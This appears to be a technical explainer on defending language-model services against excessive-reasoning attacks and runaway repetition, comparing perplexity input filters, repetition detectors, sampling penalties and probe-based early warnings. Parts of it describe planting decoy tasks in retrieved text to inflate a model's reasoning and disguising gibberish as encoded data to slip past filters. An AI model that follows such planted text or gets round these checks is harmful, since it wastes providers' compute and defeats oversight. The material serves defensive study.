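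Kumar and colleagues then tried changing the retrieved text before the reasoning model read it. In one defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o removed everything irrelevant to the user's question. In the other, a language model paraphrased the text to disrupt the planted task. They tested both defences on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, with planted text that was either generic or adapted to the surrounding document.

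| Defence | Planted text | Average reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Removing irrelevant text | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Removing irrelevant text | Adapted | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Adapted | 820 | 40% |

Removing irrelevant text worked worst on the generic version, which should have been the easier one to recognise as irrelevant. The reasoning stayed long, and the answers were entirely about the planted task. GPT-4o had probably kept the task and deleted the story. With the adapted version, the extra reasoning disappeared, but so did about half of the correct answers. (The paper's text gives 40% correct instead of the 30% in its table.)

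Paraphrasing did better, bringing reasoning below the normal level for the generic version of the attack and keeping it to about 1.5 times normal for the adapted version. Kumar and colleagues still consider that increase substantial, and accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

These accuracy figures are probably very rough. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a small sample, and accuracy rose from 60% to 100% when the attack ran without a defence, with no obvious reason for the improvement. The differences in reasoning length are larger and easier to trust, although the adapted version was not tested without a defence for comparison.

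A service that paraphrased every retrieved page would also generate about as many extra tokens for each honest request as the attack causes for a malicious one. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, the question and its retrieved text came to about 7,270 tokens, and a full paraphrase would be roughly that long. The attack added about 6,600 reasoning tokens on OpenAI's o1 model. Paraphrasing with a smaller model would take less compute, and the service could store the paraphrase of a popular page for reuse.

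Kumar and colleagues suggest two other measures on the input side, without reporting separate results for them. An application could split retrieved documents into chunks and pass on only those most relevant to the question. It could also set a limit on reasoning before the model starts, based only on the user's question, because an attacker who controls the retrieved text might otherwise use it to raise the limit. But a short question about a long contract, for example, may need far more reasoning than the question alone suggests.

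### Honest prompts that look like gibberish

Some useful text is hard to predict. Base64, a common way of writing files and other data as text, uses 64 characters. If the data is random, even the best possible scoring model can give each character a probability of only 1/64 on average. With two characters per token, the perplexity is about 64 × 64 = 4,096. Hexadecimal uses 16 characters, so its perplexity is about 16 × 16 = 256 under the same assumptions. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would flag a prompt made up mostly of Base64 and accept one made up mostly of hexadecimal, although both could be legitimate.

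The perplexity of a table of numbers also depends on the tokenizer. Random digits have a perplexity of about 10 if each digit is a token, but it can reach about 1,000 if three digits form one token, because there are a thousand possibilities. Real tables usually score lower because they contain patterns, repeated values and separators.

Software logs mix repetitive wording with unpredictable identifiers. A filter that averages unpredictability over the whole prompt may accept a log that a windowed filter flags, because one long identifier can push the average for a narrow window above the threshold.

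Source code varies even more. A model trained on code can predict neatly written code in a popular language fairly well, but not compressed code with one-letter names. Misspellings can also raise the score sharply, as the doubled-letter example showed.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity and cause false alarms, and that a single threshold may not suit every topic. It gives no false-alarm rates for these types of text. No published rates appear to exist specifically for source code, encoded strings, logs, number tables or misspelt prompts.

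Published false-positive rates come mostly from tests on ordinary English prompts. They range from almost zero for the classifier by Alon and Kamfonas to several percent for the filters tested by Jain and colleagues. The input filter used by Liu and colleagues flagged none of the short factual questions or competition problems. These results don't show how often a provider's filter would block a programmer who pastes in an error log.

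In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, honest financial passages had an average perplexity of 20.1, compared with 13.3 for passages from HotpotQA, which come from Wikipedia. The financial scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.9, so a threshold of 30 would block many honest financial passages. A threshold in the hundreds or thousands, which is more typical of gibberish filters, would block very few. The difference between topics matters most when a provider sets a strict threshold to catch mild anomalies.

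Evidence is mixed on whether perplexity filters block honest prompts in languages the scoring model knows poorly, since the model might give such text high perplexity. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the perplexity filter accepted all 315 prompts in Bengali, a language that probably made up very little of the scoring model's training data. These prompts were harmful requests, but the filter measures only how probable the text is, so harmless Bengali prompts would probably have passed too.

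One reason is the lenient threshold, which also let through most of the GCG attacks. Tokenization may be another. A tokenizer built mainly for English breaks Bengali words into tiny pieces, many of which are easy to predict from the previous piece. Perplexity averages over tokens, so these easy predictions can keep the score low even when the model is poor at Bengali.

*Luminol-AIDetect* compared detectors of machine-written text in 18 languages. Most of the competing methods failed on non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic, and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. Their error rates don't apply to gibberish filters, which do a different job, but the results show that a method that works in English needs separate testing in other languages.

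### Reducing false alarms

A provider can set a separate threshold for each language or type of content. A fast classifier sorts the prompt into a category, such as English prose, Bengali prose or source code, and the filter applies that category's threshold. For a mixed prompt, the filter can score the question and the pasted material separately. Each category needs its own large sample of honest prompts, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% amounts to only one prompt in a sample of 1,000.

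Attackers can also try to exploit separate thresholds. If the service tolerates high perplexity in encoded data, an attacker can try to make gibberish look like encoded data. The provider therefore needs to measure the detection rate within each category, including for attacks disguised as the type of text with the most lenient threshold.

*Luminol-AIDetect* compares the perplexity of a text with that of a shuffled copy, which might avoid the need for a separate threshold for each language. On machine-written text in 18 languages, its average false-alarm rate was close to zero. A gibberish filter could use the same comparison, because shuffling should make a meaningful sentence much less probable but barely affect the probability of a random string. *Luminol-AIDetect* does not test this use, and the method would probably not help with licence keys or Base64, which look equally random before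 and after shuffling.

Whatever the threshold, the provider can send flagged prompts to a slower check instead of refusing them. This is practical even with many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million honest prompts a day and flags 6.3% of them, the average for the whole-prompt filter tested by Jain and colleagues. If each check takes half a second, as Llama Guard did for Alshaalan and Rodrigues, the 63,000 extra checks take 8.75 hours of processor time a day.

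The second check has to test for something different from the first. Llama Guard detects harmful content, so it can't distinguish an honest log from an excessive-reasoning attack. An LLM judge that checks whether the prompt makes sense, like the one in Otoroshi, is more suitable.

The service can also answer the flagged prompt with a lower token limit. The limit shouldn't affect false alarms like the licence key, where the answer is short, or gibberish that fails as an attack, since a model that stops after 199 tokens never reaches it. If the gibberish does work, the lower limit reduces the number of tokens wasted.

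The smaller limit hurts users whose flagged prompts need a long answer, such as a programmer who pastes in thousands of lines of code and asks for the cause of a rare fault. The service can run the slower check when a response reaches that limit, and let the model continue if the prompt turns out to be honest. Most flagged prompts would then never need the slower check, because their answers end before the limit.

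## How does an output monitor recognise degenerate repetition?

A harmless-looking prompt doesn't help an attacker get past an output monitor. The clearest sign the monitor can look for is degenerate repetition, which even ordinary prompts can cause. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to list the 88 constellations. With the model's reasoning mode off, seven of eight runs ended in a loop.

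### Why loops keep going

Repetition loops sustain themselves because a model's recent output affects the probabilities of the next token. Once a phrase has occurred two or three times, another copy becomes likely, and each further copy makes the next one more likely. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to earlier research on decoding (the step in which software picks a token from the model's probabilities), including *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019).

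Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it:

P(long repetition) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

Here R is the probability that the response enters a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in the loop for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps in a row that count as a long repetition. Small changes in ρ have a large effect because the formula raises ρ to the power ℓ. A loop has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 steps when ρ is 90%, and about a 61% chance when ρ is 99%.

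The probability ρ that the next token continues the loop depends on which tokens the software can pick. Many services discard the least likely tokens before picking one. If the remaining tokens that continue the loop have total probability a, and those that leave it have total probability e, then ρ = a / (a + e). As the loop strengthens, e shrinks. Once every token that leaves the loop has been discarded, including the end-of-sequence token, ρ is 1 and the model repeats itself until it reaches the output cap.

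Always picking the most likely token makes loops more common, because a single dominant continuation is then enough to sustain a loop. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. The model fell into repetition in 26.6% of cases when it always picked the most likely token and in 5.9% when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. They also tested pruned versions of the model, with parts removed to reduce the computation needed to run it. Even after further training, these versions repeated themselves in about 63% of cases when they always picked the most likely token and in 12% to 15% when they picked at random. A provider that compresses its models to save computation may therefore lose some of the savings to loops.

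A loop is often easy to avoid at its onset, the first token of the first repetition. Lee and colleagues changed only the first two tokens from that point, choosing from the model's two most likely candidates, and regenerated the rest. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token.

Reasoning models can also loop because they can't resolve a doubt. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies loops of this kind. Lazaridis and colleagues describe the model as repeatedly treating its own uncertain revisions as new evidence. If the doubt is about a fact the model doesn't know, further reasoning can't supply it.

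### Verbatim loops, collapsed lists and circular reasoning

The kind of loop determines which detectors can find it. In a tight loop, the model repeats the same sequence of tokens exactly. The larger Gemma 4 models did this when asked for the episodes of the TV series *The Wire*, repeating a short phrase about one episode until they reached their token limit.

In a soft loop, the text keeps changing slightly while its content stays the same. In one response to the constellation prompt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans". The entry numbers kept rising, so no two lines were identical.

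The model can also restate the same reasoning in new words, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. In one response, Gemma 4 31B generated thousands of tokens about a single episode title, repeatedly correcting itself and starting over. Some responses like this eventually start repeating the same text continuously, but others never repeat a passage exactly.

Lazaridis and colleagues measured how common each kind was on three list prompts that often cause loops, with output caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Of 48 responses from Gemma 4 26B, 17 ended in a tight loop, 17 reached the cap in a run of corrections with varying wording, and 14 finished normally. On the 31B model, 24 ended in a tight loop, 2 in a soft loop and 6 in endless correction, and 16 finished normally. Even a perfect detector of verbatim repetition would have missed half of the 26B model's runaway responses.

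### Matching exact cycles

The simplest detector checks whether the end of the response repeats with a fixed period. It keeps a counter for each period p it covers. When a new token equals the token p places earlier, the counter for p goes up by one; otherwise it resets to zero. Once the counter reaches 2p, the last p tokens have occurred three times in a row.

Lazaridis and colleagues use this test for tight loops, with periods from 5 to 40 tokens and at least three copies. Checking all 36 periods takes 36 comparisons per new token, which is trivial next to generating the token. A five-token phrase triggers the rule after 15 tokens, and a 40-token passage after 120. The test also catches shorter loops, because a phrase that repeats every 4 tokens also repeats every 8. Such a phrase triggers the rule after 24 tokens, or six copies.

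Exact matching fails if the repeated passage is longer than the longest period it checks. It also fails if one token changes in each copy, as in a numbered list, because every mismatch resets the counter. For numbered lists, Lazaridis and colleagues remove the numbers, convert everything to lower case and standardise the spacing. They flag a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are then identical. This rule catches the collapsed constellation list, because "48. Volans" and "49. Volans" both become "volans".

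To test the two rules together, reviewers labelled 81 responses without seeing the detector's results. They judged 44 to be repetitive and 37 not. The detector flagged 36 of the 44, a detection rate of 82%, and 5 of the 37, a false-alarm rate of 13.5%. All eight misses contained long repeated blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or varied from copy to copy.

The same test included the detector from Antidoom, Liquid AI's method for training models not to loop. It flagged 26 of the 44 repetitive responses and 1 of the other 37. Of the 18 it missed, 12 were collapsed lists. These rates don't apply directly to live traffic, because Lazaridis and colleagues chose a mixture of flagged and unflagged responses.

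Antidoom's detector can also flag more responses than the detector by Lazaridis and colleagues. On 400 responses from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, Antidoom's flagged 181 and theirs flagged 74. A provider that reports how often its model loops should therefore say which rule it used, since another rule could give less than half that figure or more than double it.

### Counting repeated n-grams

A detector can also measure how many of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) in a text are repeats:

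repeated share = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams / number of all n-grams)

Suppose a response repeats the four-token phrase A B C D five times, for a total of 20 tokens. It contains 17 four-grams, but only four are distinct: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The repeated share is 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. A 20-token text with no repeated four-grams would score 0. The exact-cycle rule above would not yet flag this response, because it needs 24 tokens to detect a repeating four-token phrase.

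In practice, the detector calculates the share of repeated four-grams in a sliding window, such as the last 200 tokens, so that a long opening without repetition doesn't hide a later loop. The window's length limits which loops it can find. A 200-token window contains 197 four-grams. If the loop has a period of 50 tokens, only 50 of these are distinct, so the share is about 0.75. The share falls to 0.24 for a period of 150 tokens and to zero for a period of 200. A longer window finds longer loops but takes longer to fill with repeated text.

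A smaller n makes the measure less sensitive to small changes between repeats. Suppose each line of a collapsed list has five tokens: the number, a full stop, two tokens for "Volans" and a line break. Four of the five four-grams that start in each line contain a new number, so the repeated share is about 0.2. With two-grams, only two of the five contain a new number, and the share is about 0.6. If the repeated line were 20 tokens long and only one token changed, even four-grams would give about 0.8. A provider can calculate the share for several values of n with little extra computation.

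The threshold should be based on healthy responses, as it is for input filters. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports an average distinct four-gram share of 0.958 in responses of up to 256 tokens from three small models. The average repeated share was therefore about 0.04, even though the sample included some loops. A threshold of 0.5 is far above that average, but the average is a poor guide to code and tables, which naturally repeat more.

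Lee and colleagues use a related measure, pattern coverage, which is the share of the text that a single phrase accounts for:

coverage = (occurrences of the phrase × tokens in the phrase) / tokens in the text

A phrase's coverage is the share of the text's tokens that its occurrences make up. If the four-token phrase A B C D occurs five times in a 20-token text, it covers all 20 tokens, so its coverage is 1. The detector treats the text as degenerate if the highest coverage of any phrase exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues count a text as repetitive when repeated segments make up most of it.

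Coverage can be low even when the repeated share is high. If a model writes a 1,000-token passage and then repeats it once in full, about half of the four-grams are repeats, but a four-token phrase that occurs once in each copy covers only 8 of the 2,000 tokens. Coverage also depends on the phrase length. In a loop with a period of 12 tokens, a four-token phrase covers only a third of the text, which is below a threshold of one half, so the detector has to try several lengths to avoid missing such a loop.

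### Compression and the model's confidence

An output monitor can use a compression program to measure repetition without assuming a fixed phrase length or period. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier copy, so a looping response shrinks much more than ordinary prose. The monitor compresses the recent text and divides the compressed size by the original size. A very low ratio suggests a loop.

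Compression works well even when a number changes in each line, because the program can still replace the rest of the line with a reference to earlier text. The standard gzip method looks back 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English, so it can find much longer loops than a 40-token cycle detector. But logs, tables and repetitive code also compress very well, so the threshold depends on the kind of text.

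A monitor can also use the model's own token probabilities to detect repetition. Lee and colleagues observed that the average probability of repeated tokens rises as a loop continues and then levels off. A monitor can calculate the perplexity of the last few hundred tokens from the probabilities the model has already produced. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. Unlike an input filter, a repetition monitor flags unusually low perplexity.

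Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of a loop, because text can be predictable without repeating itself. A model that copies a paragraph from the prompt, for example, may give every token a probability close to 1. Low perplexity also probably does little to detect reasoning that repeats the same ideas in new words, because the model has several plausible ways to continue. It is more useful as a second check on text that another detector has flagged.

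### The saturation detector in EMO

A looping model eventually stops using new words, and a detector can measure this directly. Xia, Tang and Deng (2026) needed such a detector for the experiments in *EMO* on improving models' answers, because their Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models sometimes filled the whole token budget with a short cycle. The researchers already had a detector for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens, and added what they call an information-saturation detector.

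The saturation detector starts after the first 4,000 tokens. It measures the rate of new tokens in each of the last three windows of 200 tokens and compares it with a baseline window of 400 tokens. If the rate is below 0.10 in all three windows, it stops the response. The description doesn't make clear whether this means that fewer than 10% of the tokens in each window are absent from the baseline, or that new tokens appear at less than a tenth of the baseline rate.

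This measure depends on whether tokens are new, not on their order. It should therefore catch loops with long periods and lists with changing numbers, if the repeated material has already appeared in the baseline. It might also catch some circular reasoning, because a model that keeps rephrasing one doubt tends to reuse the same words. Xia and colleagues don't report results for the different kinds of loop.

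On a calibration set, the detector caught 97% of degenerate responses and raised no false alarms on normal ones. It also made the experiments on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, run about 12 times faster. Measured accuracy barely fell, because degenerate responses are almost always wrong.

These detection figures are promising but weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a live service. Researchers normally use a calibration set to choose a detector's thresholds, and a detector tends to do better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones. The description also doesn't give the set's size. With 50 normal responses, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. With 1,000, the rate could be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million requests.

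The rule may also have had few chances to flag a normal answer by mistake. The detector can't flag an answer that ends before 4,000 tokens, and these Llama models' normal answers to benchmark questions are probably often shorter than that. Reasoning models regularly exceed that length on legitimate problems. A provider would need to test the rule on long, normal reasoning traces, where the same symbols and phrases recur for good reasons, and on long tables of numbers, which a tokenizer may build from a small set of digit tokens.

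### Legitimate repetition

Some useful responses meet the definition of a loop. The table applies three of the rules above to five such responses. The cycle rule requires three copies with a period of 5 to 40 tokens, the four-gram rule uses a threshold of 0.5 in a 200-token window, and the line rule requires four identical lines after list numbers are removed. The results are calculated, not tested, and may vary with how the tokenizer splits the text.

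| Legitimate response | Exact cycle | Repeated four-grams | Identical lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-word sentence that the user asked for fifty times, one per line | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| A grid of zeros with 20 rows and 20 columns | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| The line under the header of a twelve-column table, made of dashes and bars | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| A numbered list of 20 software tests, all marked "Passed" | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
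| Nested code that ends with four closing brackets on separate lines | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

Lazaridis and colleagues found similar false alarms. Gemma 4 31B often checked its constellation list letter by letter in the reasoning trace, noting that no names began with W, X, Y or Z. With list markers removed, these lines looked identical, so the detector reported a soft loop. This happened in 8 of the 16 responses that finished normally on the prompts with longer output caps. All eight contained the full list of 88 names, so stopping them at the alarm would have discarded correct answers.

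That result comes from only three prompts, one of which caused all the false alarms, so it doesn't give a general rate. The 81 responses in the audit were also all lists. Neither that audit nor the benchmarks used by Xia and colleagues can show how often a monitor would interrupt a programmer or an accountant.

A monitor can avoid many false alarms by requiring a minimum length of repetition. The line under a table header might take 25 tokens, while a runaway loop continues for thousands. A monitor that waits for 300 tokens of repetition ignores the header line, the closing brackets and the list of 20 tests. Waiting uses some extra computation, but not much compared with letting the loop run to the output cap.

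Requiring two measures to agree also helps. The list of passed tests has identical lines but a low share of repeated four-grams, so a monitor that needs both signals would not flag it. That monitor would also miss the collapsed constellation list, whose share of repeated four-grams is only about 0.2. A provider could use two-grams for the second check instead, but the list of tests would then score higher too.

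No threshold can distinguish repetition the user asked for, such as the fifty sentences or the grid of zeros, from the output of a stuck model, because the text is the same and only the prompt shows the difference. A monitor that reads only the output can at best allow repetition up to a generous length and then stop it.

### Preventing loops during sampling

A service can also try to prevent loops by adjusting token probabilities before it picks each token. A repetition penalty makes every token that has already appeared less likely. In the common version, the software divides a token's score by the penalty if the score is positive and multiplies it if the score is negative, then converts the scores to probabilities. A penalty of 1 has no effect. A presence penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount once from the score of any token that has appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts it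 for each earlier occurrence. The strictest method, n-gram blocking, forbids any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice.

These methods don't distinguish a loop from normal reuse, which is a problem for code. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long program in Rust, 30 times at each penalty. At penalties of 1 and 1.15, all 30 programs passed their check for corrupted text. At 1.30, only 8 passed. The other 22 reached the output limit, and at least 20 of them contained invented commands or other invalid code. In one case, the model replaced the correct command `writeln!`, which it had already used several times, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist.

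Every run without a penalty had finished on its own, so the penalty caused the kind of runaway responses it was meant to stop. The larger 31B model produced valid programs at all three settings. This test used a single prompt, but it shows that a provider can't copy a setting from one model to another without testing it.

Weidmann and colleagues found lower scores on more general tests with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A repetition penalty reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 92.1% to 88.4%, and n-gram blocking reduced it to 81.2%. With their own method, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), accuracy was 92.0%.

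DRY penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that matches an earlier run, and looks up which token came next on that occasion. If the matching run has at least L tokens, DRY subtracts a penalty from that token's score:

penalty = λ × β^(n − L)

Here n is the length of the match, λ sets the strength of the penalty and β sets how fast it grows. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. With these values, a two-token match gives a penalty of 0.8, which roughly halves the token's odds. A five-token match gives a penalty of 4.3, which divides the odds by about 73. A ten-token match gives a penalty of 70, which practically rules the token out.

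DRY's matches can't extend across certain tokens, called sequence breakers, which include line breaks, colons and quotation marks. The breakers protect text whose format has to repeat. On prompts that asked for tables and dialogues, DRY wrongly penalised a required formatting token at 1.2% of steps with the breakers and 28.4% without them.

Across three small models, DRY cut the share of steps that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3% and n-gram blocking to 4.3%. The responses were at most 256 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens.

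A monitor could use the same match lengths to detect repetition without changing any probabilities. Most matches should be short in normal text, whereas in a tight loop they grow with every token until a breaker interrupts them.

The LZ penalty uses a similar principle from Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind gzip. It makes a token less likely when it would extend a match that a compression program could encode in few bits.

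Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRY acts only on exact repetition, not repeated meaning. The breakers probably also weaken it against soft loops. In the collapsed constellation list, each line follows a line break and contains a new number, so the match before "Volans" is only one token, the full stop, which is too short to trigger a penalty. DRY would then penalise the second token of the name only slightly.

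Preventing repetition also doesn't guarantee that the response ends. On the three prompts with longer output caps, a repetition penalty of 1.15 reduced tight loops from 24 to 4 of Gemma 4 31B's 48 responses. But soft loops rose from 2 to 9 and endless corrections from 6 to 17, so normal finishes rose only from 16 to 18. The penalty helped the 26B model much more, raising normal finishes from 14 to 29.

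Lazaridis and colleagues found the same problem when they trained Qwen3.5-4B with Antidoom's method. The best version of the model produced no detectable loops on 400 prompts. But its responses still reached the token limit on 113 of the 181 prompts where Antidoom's detector had flagged the original model's response, and a repetition monitor would miss all 113.

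## How soon can an output monitor stop a loop?

A text rule can't recognise a loop until some text has repeated, so the loop has always begun by then. Whether that delay matters depends on the monitor's job. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three jobs that researchers often measure with the same numbers:

- Response classification gives one verdict on a finished response.
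- Failure detection raises an alarm while the loop is under way.
- Early warning raises an alarm before the loop's onset.

Classifying a response after it has finished saves no tokens. Detecting a loop while it is running saves the tokens that the rest of the loop would have used. A warning before the loop starts could save all of the loop's tokens, and it gives the provider a chance to redirect the response.

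### Why a near-perfect score can mean no savings

Studies usually evaluate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The monitor scores every token, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole response, so AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm came before the loop or at its very end.

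De Negri and colleagues show that a rule can detect loops accurately without saving any tokens. Their rule flags only the last token of a response that has reached the output cap, and its AUROC was above 0.998 on all three models they tested. They count a response as degenerate only if it keeps looping until the cap, so every degenerate response triggers the rule, and very few healthy responses run that long. But by the time the rule triggers, the model has generated every token the service allows.

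Accuracy is no more informative. For one model, 3.2% of the test responses were degenerate, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 96.8% of the time.

The researchers also altered the scores of three trained monitors within each response. 1% to 2% of the first alarms came before the loop when they kept only the highest score, compared with about 95% when they shuffled the scores among the tokens. Neither change affects a response's highest score, so AUROC was the same in both cases.

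### How PREWARN measures timing

De Negri and colleagues instead propose a test procedure called PREWARN. It requires a label marking where each loop starts and an alarm threshold that the tester sets in advance.

They applied it to the Swiss model Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning. None of the three is a reasoning model, and the loops arose without any attack.

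An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read every response that reached the limit, together with its prompt, and quoted the text where the loop began. Human reviewers checked all of these labels in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of the judge's loop verdicts but moved the start of the loop in 26% of the confirmed cases on Apertus. In ten of those cases, the judge had placed the start between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. Without these corrections, an alarm in the middle of a loop could have counted as an early warning.

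The onset is the first token of the loop's first copy, before anything has repeated. This standard is strict for text rules, because even an ideal rule cannot stop the loop until the first copy has ended.

For the main comparison, the researchers set each monitor's threshold as low as possible while keeping false alarms to at most 5% of the healthy responses in a separate validation set. This limit applies to whole responses, and a long response gives the monitor thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor that flagged tokens at random could therefore flag only about one token in 10,000 without exceeding the limit.

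### Text rules, confidence rules and probes

The text rules in the comparison measure repetition in the latest tokens. One counts how often the most recent n-gram has already occurred. Another calculates the share of n-grams in a window that are repeated, and a third calculates the share of tokens that also appeared shortly before. Two confidence rules use the model's token probabilities, because a looping model assigns very high probability to its next token.

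The other monitors are linear probes, which use the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. A probe takes the activations of one layer and turns them into a score:

sₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of normalised activations at token t, w holds one learned weight for each of them, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. De Negri and colleagues trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe leaves the model unchanged, while an adapted probe adds small trainable parts to the layers it depends on, which can make the signal easier to extract.

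The table shows the results on Apertus, where 116 test responses were degenerate. The early-warning rate is the share of degenerate responses whose first alarm came before the onset, excluding those with no alarm.

| Monitor | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after the onset |
| Output-cap rule | 100% | 0% | 3,276 after |
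| Count of the latest n-gram | 99% | 14% | 187 after |
| Share of repeated n-grams | 93% | 30% | 148 after |
| Share of recently used tokens | 100% | 27% | 230 after |
| Entropy | 100% | 11% | 536 after |
| Negative log-probability | 100% | 13% | 400 after |
| Frozen probe | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| Adapted probe | 100% | 72% | 232 before |

Random alarms have an early-warning rate of 25% because some of them happen to fall before the loop starts. The text and confidence rules did little better than that, and some did worse. When the rule based on the share of repeated n-grams raised an early alarm, the response had often been repetitive from the start, which set off the alarm. This rule worked best with windows of at least 1,024 tokens, and it flagged a good deal of text long before the loop.

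The probes were the only monitors that warned before most loops. They did so on Llama too, where the frozen probe warned before 59% of loops and its median first alarm came 137 tokens before the onset. On Mistral, the frozen probe detected 99% of loops but warned before only 26%, and its median alarm came 108 tokens after the onset. The better of the two adapted probes warned before 39%.

The failure on Mistral may come from the model itself. On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probe flagged tokens about three times as often in the last 256 tokens before the loop began as in earlier text. On Mistral, it flagged 3% of those tokens and 5% of earlier ones, so the activations seemed to contain no warning of the loop. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signal may be weak or absent in Mistral until the loop begins.

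Even on Apertus and Llama, the probes may partly measure how long a response has been running. Most loops began after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes also flagged healthy responses more as they grew longer. A service whose healthy responses are much longer could therefore have more false alarms.

### Stricter budgets and unfamiliar prompts

A 5% false-alarm budget allows many false alarms. On Apertus, 1,000 responses would include about 32 loops and 968 healthy responses. At the frozen probe's false-alarm rate of 5.6% in the test, the healthy responses would trigger about 54 false alarms, more than the number of loops. A provider that wants fewer false alarms has to raise the threshold, which eliminates most of the early warnings. The table gives the frozen probe's early-warning rate and the median position of its first alarm.

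| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, 38 tokens after the onset | 18%, 250 after | 8%, 300 after |
| 5% | 66%, 172 before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| 10% | 75%, 253 before | 72%, 368 before | 38%, 57 after |

With a 1% budget, the frozen probe was in effect a fast detector, and it acted sooner than the text rules. On Apertus, the n-gram count needed 327 tokens after the loop began.

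The frozen probes' early-warning rate also fell on two prompt sets not used in training, one of programming problems and one of medical questions. It was 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm came after the onset on all three models.

That drop may be due more to the threshold than to the probes. On the new prompts, only about 0.3% of healthy responses raised an alarm instead of the intended 5%, so the threshold was much too strict. The early-warning rates are also close to those in the 1% row of the table. A provider that recalibrated the threshold on its own traffic might recover some of the warnings.

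The adapted probes did better on the new prompts, but unevenly. On Apertus, the probe from the first table warned before all 24 loops. On Llama, the corresponding probe warned before 95% of the loops on programming problems but only 2% of those on medical questions. A probe's good average on one mixture of prompts is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### What is an earlier alarm worth?

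If the provider only wants to stop the loop, late detection already achieves most of the saving. The output-cap rule acts on the last token, so its median delay on Apertus, 3,276 tokens, is also the median length of the loop. The n-gram count raised its alarm 187 tokens after the onset. Stopping there avoids

(3,276 − 187) / 3,276 ≈ 94%

of the loop. This is an illustration from medians, not a measured saving, because the two medians need not come from the same response. The frozen probe's alarm came 359 tokens earlier than that of the n-gram count, which is about 9% of a 4,096-token response.

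The gain from an earlier alarm shrinks further when the output cap is higher. With the same onset and a cap of 32,000 tokens, the loop would run for about 31,000 tokens, and a delay of 187 tokens would be less than 1% of that length.

False alarms can cancel the gain from stopping loops earlier. Among 1,000 Apertus responses, the frozen probe would save about 11,500 tokens by stopping 32 loops 359 tokens earlier than the n-gram count. But its false-alarm rate was 5.6%, compared with 3.2% for the n-gram count, so it would also interrupt about 23 more healthy responses. If the service has to regenerate those, and each takes more than about 500 tokens, the probe wastes more tokens than it saves.

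Missed loops can also waste more tokens than late alarms. On Llama, the n-gram count caught 81% of the loops, with a median delay of 156 tokens, while the share of repeated n-grams caught 99%, with a delay of 231. By the same rough method, and assuming that missed loops are as long as detected ones, the n-gram count avoids about 77% of all looping tokens and the share of repeated n-grams about 91%. A provider choosing between text rules should compare their detection rates first.

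### When a warning still matters

An early warning is more useful to a provider that wants to rescue the response. The provider could steer the model away from looping by adjusting its activations during generation, or resample by discarding the latest tokens and generating new ones. Both should be easier before the loop strengthens. De Negri and colleagues did not test any such intervention, so nobody knows yet how many loops their warnings would prevent.

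After a late alarm, a service can also delete everything from the onset of the loop and resample from there. Lee and colleagues found that changing two tokens at the onset removed most of the repetition, which suggests that resampling often works. The delay then wastes a few hundred tokens.

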